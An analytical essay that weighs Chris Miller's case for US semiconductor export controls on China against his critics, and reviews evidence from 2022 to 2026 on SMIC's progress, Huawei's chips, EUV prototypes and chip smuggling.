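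The contrast with the Soviet Union is one of degree, however, because Soviet chip factories also relied on imported machines. Better-enforced controls would probably have hurt them too, and Miller may underestimate how much.

The other causes of the Soviet lag probably best explain how Miller could hold both that controls added little to Soviet troubles and that they could do China great damage. If Soviet factories couldn't make good use of foreign technology, denying them more of it changed little. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, a study from Stanford's Hoover History Lab, make this argument about any economy that is badly organised for using imports to innovate. By the same logic, a country that uses foreign technology well loses more when it is cut off.

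This would remove the contradiction but somewhat weaken Miller's wider argument. If China is better than the Soviet Union at using foreign technology, the Soviet failure is weaker evidence that China will fail. China may also be better at building replacements for technology the controls block.

### Why China may differ from the Soviet Union

Lind and Mastanduno base their argument on that difference. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, they call the present situation "the worst of both worlds", because China both obtains banned technology and has an economy that can absorb and spread it. Their main example is solar power. The Chinese government created demand at home, and the industry drew on Australian research and Californian venture capital. China now accounts for 80 per cent of the world's solar cell exports and a similar share of lithium-ion batteries. They suggest that scarcity may even be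 speeding up Chinese innovation by forcing AI companies to write more efficient software and combine different kinds of chips.

China's progress in solar panels may be a poor guide to its progress in chips. In the interview summarised by TBPN Digest, Miller says that hundreds of competing firms drove progress in solar power and electric cars, whereas chipmaking costs so much that a few state-backed companies dominate it. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Beijing had been a "mediocre venture capitalist", with successes in chip design but also many failures and some frauds. In one case from *Chip War*, alleged scam artists with fake TSMC business cards persuaded Wuhan's city government to invest in their chip company. They then hired TSMC's former head of research and bought a lithography machine from ASML.

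Levin and colleagues take a position between these two. They judge that China has generally used American technology better than the Soviet Union did, but is still held back by some of the same faults, including political control of private firms and weak links between universities and industry. Between 1991 and 2002, China spent about 95 per cent of its budget for imported technology on hardware, and very little on licences that would have conveyed know-how. That figure was already old when the study appeared, and much of the study's other evidence on how well China absorbs foreign technology dates from 2015 or earlier. Levin and colleagues conclude that China's weaknesses may preserve the American lead better than export restrictions do, and they favour a short list of controls that allies enforce together.

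Recruitment is another difference. The Soviet Union had Barr and Sarant, while China, as Galeev and Sastry note, has recruited specialists from ASML and TSMC and top graduates from universities around the world. Engineers can bring unwritten knowledge that can't be learned from a stolen chip. Miller credits much of SMIC's progress to engineers from Western, Taiwanese and Singaporean firms, but he thinks a few star hires are not enough, because a factory missing a tenth of the necessary expertise produces chips that don't work. TSMC needed hundreds of Taiwanese engineers on site to start its factory in Arizona, according to TBPN Digest. The need for so many experts also weakens Goldhammer's comparison with Slater, who could memorize much of what he needed.

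China can also retaliate against chip controls in ways the Soviet Union could not. Galeev and Sastry point to its rare earth minerals and to its export markets, which the Soviet computer industry never had. Soviet-made computers rarely crossed borders even within the Eastern Bloc. Lind and Mastanduno write that the Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' total trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In April 2025 the Trump administration extended its controls to American chip-design software and an Nvidia chip called the H20. By August it had reversed course, reportedly in return for Chinese concessions on critical minerals.

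According to Galeev and Sastry, Chinese policy discussions tend to focus on ChinCom, the stricter embargo that the United States and its allies placed on China after it entered the Korean War. ChinCom was a punishment, unlike CoCom, which was meant for long competition with another superpower. Someone who compares today's controls to ChinCom will probably see them as punitive too, and is unlikely to believe American assurances that they cover only a few sensitive technologies.

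Lind and Mastanduno still do not want to abandon controls. In the Texas National Security Review podcast *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, Mastanduno says they are worth the effort if the list of controlled items stays short and governments expect only a modest contribution from them. Lind thinks they have given the United States some time, which it needs to use to strengthen its own research and workforce. Miller said something similar in 2023, though he expected a longer delay.

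David Goldman's objection is more basic. He thinks the newest chips matter less than Miller supposes. In Law & Liberty's *Chipperdämmerung*, he argues that older chips already power the missiles and satellites with which China dominates its own coast. He compares chips to nineteenth-century railways, whose reach mattered more to armies than whether the trains ran at 40 or 70 miles an hour. He also noticed a loophole within weeks of the October 2022 rules, when Nvidia announced a slower version of its A100 chip that it could still sell to China.

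Miller accepts that most chips in tanks and missiles are simple. But he told Noahpinion that the features that give one side an advantage need better chips, many of them in the data centres and networks that guide and train the weapons. For example, a missile needs better chips to dodge defences while the enemy jams its satellite signal. Goldman is probably right about a war over Taiwan in the near future, since controls can't remove weapons that China already has. Miller is thinking of Chinese military power five to ten years ahead, when AI may matter more.

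### What remains in dispute

The disagreement about absorption concerns chipmaking, so China's success with solar panels and batteries can't settle it. Better evidence would come from seeing whether Chinese chip factories can raise their yields and improve their processes after foreign suppliers withdraw their help. The Soviet plant at Yerevan failed even with its supplier's help, so a Chinese factory that did well without it would strongly suggest that the Soviet precedent does not apply.

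Miller's critics offer less direct evidence against him on toolmaking. They show that China has money, engineers and experience of catching up in other industries, but that doesn't address his point about reliability. A working EUV prototype before 2032 would beat the forecast in his book, but it wouldn't show that the machine could run day after day in a factory at a reasonable cost.

Miller and his critics agree that controlled technology leaks into China, and he has moved towards their view of the scale. They differ on how much the leaks matter. Someone who wants to keep every advanced chip out of China has to count the millions that reached Huawei as a failure. Miller can still argue that the controls work as long as they keep out chipmaking machines, because a smuggled chip does not help China make more chips.

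Whether controls speed up China's self-reliance may be the hardest question to settle. In 2023 Miller suggested tracking how fast leading Chinese firms improve their manufacturing compared with foreign firms, and how much of China's own chip market the Chinese firms win. A rising market share would fit his critics' argument that controls drive customers to Chinese firms. But the share would also rise if Beijing pressed companies to buy Chinese chips even when they were worse, a possibility Miller had already raised.

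## China's chip industry under controls, 2022 to 2026

Four years of export controls have produced some evidence on these disputes. The evidence is imperfect because the United States tightened its rules until early 2025, then relaxed several of them, and tightened them again in November 2026.

### How the controls changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issued the October 2022 rule. It covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the rule a year later. In December 2024 BIS added more equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. The next month, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025) added more checks on who was ordering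 advanced chips.

The Trump administration then relaxed several rules. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the Biden administration had issued in its last weeks, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In August it reversed its ban on the H20. In November it began a one-year suspension of a rule on affiliates of blacklisted firms (Federal Register, 2025).

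The largest relaxation concerned Nvidia's H200. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed it would refuse a licence to sell such a chip to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review. China may receive at most half as many of a given chip as American customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, and Nvidia sold them $2.4 billion of the chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping them but did not explain why.

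Two days later a new rule took effect. Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad that they could not import, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop them. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide companies based in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. About 570 chips at the limit set by the January rule would reach that threshold. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for American companies there. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue.

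In December 2026, China can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips, and it can buy the H200 in theory but not in practice. It can't buy EUV machines either, but ASML still sells it some older lithography machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would target the most capable of these, called immersion machines, and the servicing of those already in China. It would give allies 150 days to adopt matching rules, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). The Dutch government opposes the bill, and Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden have backed the Dutch position, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency.

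These changes make it hard to say what the controls achieved. If a Chinese AI company did well in 2026, it may have been using H200s that Washington had allowed to be sold. The rules on manufacturing equipment changed less, and mostly in one direction, so they are a fairer test of Miller's argument than the rules on finished chips.

### Is the lag shrinking?

Huawei surprised many people in Washington in August 2023 by releasing the Mate 60, a phone whose 7 nm processor SMIC had made without EUV machines. SMIC used DUV light and printed the finest layers in several passes, each of which adds cost and raises the risk of defects. DW's *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026) likens SMIC's 7 nm chips to those TSMC released in 2018, which puts SMIC about five years behind TSMC when the Mate 60 appeared.

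SMIC has since improved the process. Its latest version, N+3, makes the Kirin 9030 processor that Huawei introduced in late 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis took one apart, and *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) reported the results in June. The chip's finest wires are 32.5 nm apart, closer than on Intel's newest process, 18A, but its transistor density is 38 per cent lower. *華為新晶片殘酷真相曝！中芯靠蠻力追趕台積電 效能慘輸3年*, from the Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網, adds that the density roughly equals that of TSMC's enhanced 7 nm process, and that doing without EUV has meant high costs and low yields. It rates the processor's performance as equal to that of the best phones of three years earlier. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Ariel Lee, 2026) also found a large gap in energy efficiency.

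TSMC introduced its enhanced 7 nm processes in 2019 and 2020, so the Kirin 9030 came five to six years later. That matches the estimate Miller gave in July 2025. By these dates, the manufacturing lag has hardly changed since the Mate 60. The chip's manufacturer has made good progress for a company without EUV machines, but it isn't catching up with TSMC.

Node names and densities leave out yield, which determines what a chip costs. Chris McGuire, a former American official, had to assume SMIC's yields when he compared Huawei and Nvidia in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from autumn 2025. He called 30 per cent generous and thought 10 per cent could be right. At 10 per cent, SMIC has to process three times as many wafers as at 30 per cent to get the same number of working chips.

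McGuire focused mainly on the performance of AI chips, where the gap is wider and growing. Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, roughly equalled Nvidia's three-year-old H100 on paper, and Nvidia's best chip was about four times as powerful. Huawei's published plans included nothing better than the 910C until the end of 2027, when Nvidia expected to have a chip 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. McGuire worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, so he has a stake in showing that the controls work. But he took these figures from the two companies' plans, and Huawei had no obvious reason to understate its own.

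McGuire also estimated, from a Commerce Department figure and a press report, that Huawei would make 200,000 to 300,000 AI chips in 2025, though others believed it could make millions. Nvidia was making about five million. To match Nvidia's total computing power in 2027, Huawei would need about 200 million chips. Even on McGuire's generous assumptions, those would take 11 million wafers, and TSMC's entire production is 17 million a year. But China doesn't need to match Nvidia's worldwide sales to train good AI models, so this calculation is more relevant to competition in export markets than to what Chinese laboratories can do.

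Huawei's history suggests that manufacturing is the problem. In 2019 it designed an AI chip, the Ascend 910, that was better on paper than Nvidia's best, and TSMC made it. Then American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC. According to McGuire, Huawei made no more AI chips until 2024, and the next one was substantially worse. Huawei was by then relying on a weaker factory, so the decline is much as Miller's argument about choke points would predict.

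Huawei is trying to make up some of the difference through chip design. *Huawei's new Kirin processor first to use LogicFolding tech, firm says* (Deng, 2026) describes a method that shortens the distance signals travel inside a chip. This fits Lind and Mastanduno's suggestion that scarcity may speed up innovation, but the evidence so far comes mainly from Huawei.

The quality of Chinese AI models is a poor guide to the state of China's chip industry, because a good model may reflect clever software or American hardware. Chinese laboratories have trained models on Nvidia chips as well as Chinese ones. DW cites an estimate that Chinese models had about 15 per cent of the world market by late 2025, but low prices helped them win that share. TBPN Digest reports that in his 2025 interview Miller found it odd that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, complained of too little computing power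 while many Chinese data centres seemed partly idle. If he is right, some of the shortage comes from how China uses its chips.

SMIC's progress toward the next node, 5 nm, should provide clearer evidence on manufacturing. TSMC began producing 5 nm chips in volume in 2020, so SMIC would do the same in 2025 or 2026 if its lag stayed at five to six years. Without EUV, that step is much harder than the last one. If SMIC is still refining 7 nm in 2028, its lag will have grown to at least eight years. If it is selling 5 nm chips at a competitive price before then, the evidence will favor Lind and Mastanduno's argument.

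### Can China replace foreign tools?

In 2025 Miller thought Chinese toolmakers were further behind than SMIC, by about ten years. That affects SMIC's position, because China's most advanced factories still ran mainly on Western machines. Chinese buyers provided about half of the major toolmakers' worldwide revenue in 2024, according to TBPN Digest. China would not have spent so much on those machines if it could have replaced them, though some of the buying was probably stockpiling against future controls.

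The EUV lithography machine is the hardest chipmaking tool to replace, and China has moved faster than many people expected toward building its own. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers. It could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

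Either date would be only two to four years earlier than Miller's 2022 forecast of "perhaps in a decade". Miller also predicted that the machine would no longer be cutting edge by then, and ASML is already selling the next generation. His argument about reliability has not yet been tested. But the involvement of former ASML engineers does support his critics, who had stressed China's ability to recruit people with unwritten knowledge.

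China has done best in memory chips. By mid-2025 YMTC had come close to the leading edge in the flash memory that stores files, and CXMT in the working memory that computers use while running, though both still had trouble producing enough. Lind and Mastanduno could fairly cite them as cases of absorption, because a Soviet-style industry would have struggled to get this close even with imported machines. But AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is harder to make. McGuire lists it among Huawei's main constraints, because the December 2024 rule left China to supply its own.

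The question behind the MATCH Act is whether China can do without foreign machines in its older factories. ASML, which expects to earn about 20 per cent of this year's revenue in China, calls the bill a bad idea that would speed up Chinese toolmaking, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The company has an obvious interest in opposing the bill, which puts up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). But it may still be right, since it knows better than most how good its Chinese rivals are.

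If the bill passed and ASML's engineers stopped servicing machines in China, SMIC's yields would test Miller's argument about choke points. Jinhua's production stopped within months in a similar position, and a collapse in SMIC's yields would show that China remains as dependent as he believes. If SMIC kept its yields steady for a year or two with Chinese parts and technicians, his argument would look much weaker. Without such a cutoff, the most useful figure would be the share of Chinese machines at each manufacturing step on SMIC's 7 nm lines, because China could supply most of the machines and still depend on foreigners for lithography.

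### How much depends on foreign and diverted goods?

Some of China's apparent progress came from Taiwan. Shell companies ordered several million chips from TSMC, apparently for Huawei, and these seem to have included many of the processors in Huawei's Ascend chips. McGuire says that TSMC made many of the 910B processors, two of which go into each 910C, but that outsiders don't know the proportion. If TSMC made two million of them, that would be enough for a million 910Cs, more than three times his highest estimate of Huawei's output in 2025. His output estimates may also include chips that Huawei assembled from stockpiled TSMC processors.

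Uncertainty about who made the 910Bs affects the comparison in both directions. McGuire points out that if TSMC made most of them, American enforcement failed badly, but SMIC is also weaker than it looks.

Nvidia's chips reached China too. AIAIAI.FYI's December summary, *SemiAnalysis* (2026), reports SemiAnalysis's estimate that restricted Nvidia chips in China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts in total. If each chip takes one to two kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that means between 750,000 and 1.5 million chips. Even the lower number is more than twice McGuire's upper figure for Huawei's output in 2025. SemiAnalysis sells its data to investors and the industry, so it has a commercial interest both in striking findings and in being right.

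American and Singaporean authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a company founded in Singapore that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in South-East Asia. Investigators suspect that some of its Nvidia chips went on to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. The case is unproven, and much of Megaspeed's business may have been renting out chips that stayed in Malaysia. Renting out chips was evidently a large business. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion in cloud contracts that the November rule has delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

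Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips to China under licence in its last quarter, about 2 per cent of its reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion.

If McGuire is roughly right about Huawei's output, foreign chips still provide most of China's advanced computing power. Lind and Mastanduno were right that China would keep obtaining large amounts of banned technology. Miller's loose forecast that GPU controls would be "partially effective" has also held up. His firmer prediction, that China would not get advanced lithography machines through third countries, has held up better. But Reuters reported that the Shenzhen team had salvaged parts from older ASML machines, so components can get past the controls even when whole machines don't.

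Teardowns could show how much SMIC makes, because its processors are visibly different from TSMC's. A large sample of Ascend chips, sorted by date of sale, would show what share each company made. SMIC's output will also become easier to estimate over time, because the shell-company network closed in 2024. Huawei must eventually exhaust its stock of TSMC processors, and any growth in its output after that will have to come from Chinese factories.

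### Have controls sped up self-reliance?

Spending rose after 2022, but it had been rising before. China's main state fund for chips raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The increase was 69 per cent in 2024, up from 47 per cent in 2019, which gives weak support to the view that the controls mattered. But the fund is only one of many sources of funding, and Washington had already begun restricting Huawei by 2019, so even the second round may have been partly a response to American policy.

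DW agrees with the critics that the restrictions pushed Beijing to accelerate an existing plan. It reports that the government has since put hundreds of billions of dollars into chip production, but gives no comparable figure for earlier years. It also reports that China's new five-year plan plays down earlier goals of dominance in chips and treats chips as one part of a larger effort in AI, which fits the critics' view less well.

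When Washington offered Chinese companies the H200, a better chip than any Huawei could make, the Chinese government restricted imports. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had withheld approval for large shipments, while several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Huawei's entire production target for 2026 was also 600,000 chips, according to the report McGuire cites. Chinese officials were evidently willing to leave their AI companies short of computing power to protect the market for domestic chips.

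Miller said in 2023 that Beijing had learned nothing new from the controls, and this episode is some evidence against that claim. Before 2022, Chinese companies bought Nvidia's best chips and the government let them. It most likely changed its mind because it had seen the supply cut off, though Huawei's improvement must have made the decision easier. The episode also supports Miller's warning about market share, because Huawei will now win customers whether or not its chips are good.

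Chinese firms have gained business. SMIC's revenue reached a record $9.3 billion in 2025, and Hua Hong, the second-largest Chinese contract manufacturer, ran its factories at 106 per cent of their nominal capacity. DW, citing the research firm Rhodium Group, puts China's share of the older kinds of chip used in cars and appliances at roughly 30 per cent. Producers need this civilian volume to move down the learning curve, and in this respect China looks much as Lind and Mastanduno describe it.

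The controls mostly don't restrict older chips. China has made the most progress where it could still buy foreign machines, which suggests that the controls have delayed it more than they have spurred it on. But older chips are also easier to make, which may explain some of the difference.

In September 2026, Huawei said its newest phone processor contained no American-made components, according to *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made* (Amir, 2026). It had also declared its phones free of American parts in 2019. Neither statement covers the machines used to make the chips, for which China depends most on foreign suppliers.

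Orders for Chinese-made tools would be better evidence of the controls' effect than total spending or sales. Each new American rule covered only some machines. If, soon after a rule took effect, Chinese factories switched to domestic suppliers for the machines it covered but kept importing the rest, the controls were probably responsible. If they switched at the same rate for both kinds, Miller would be right that Beijing was going to make this switch anyway.
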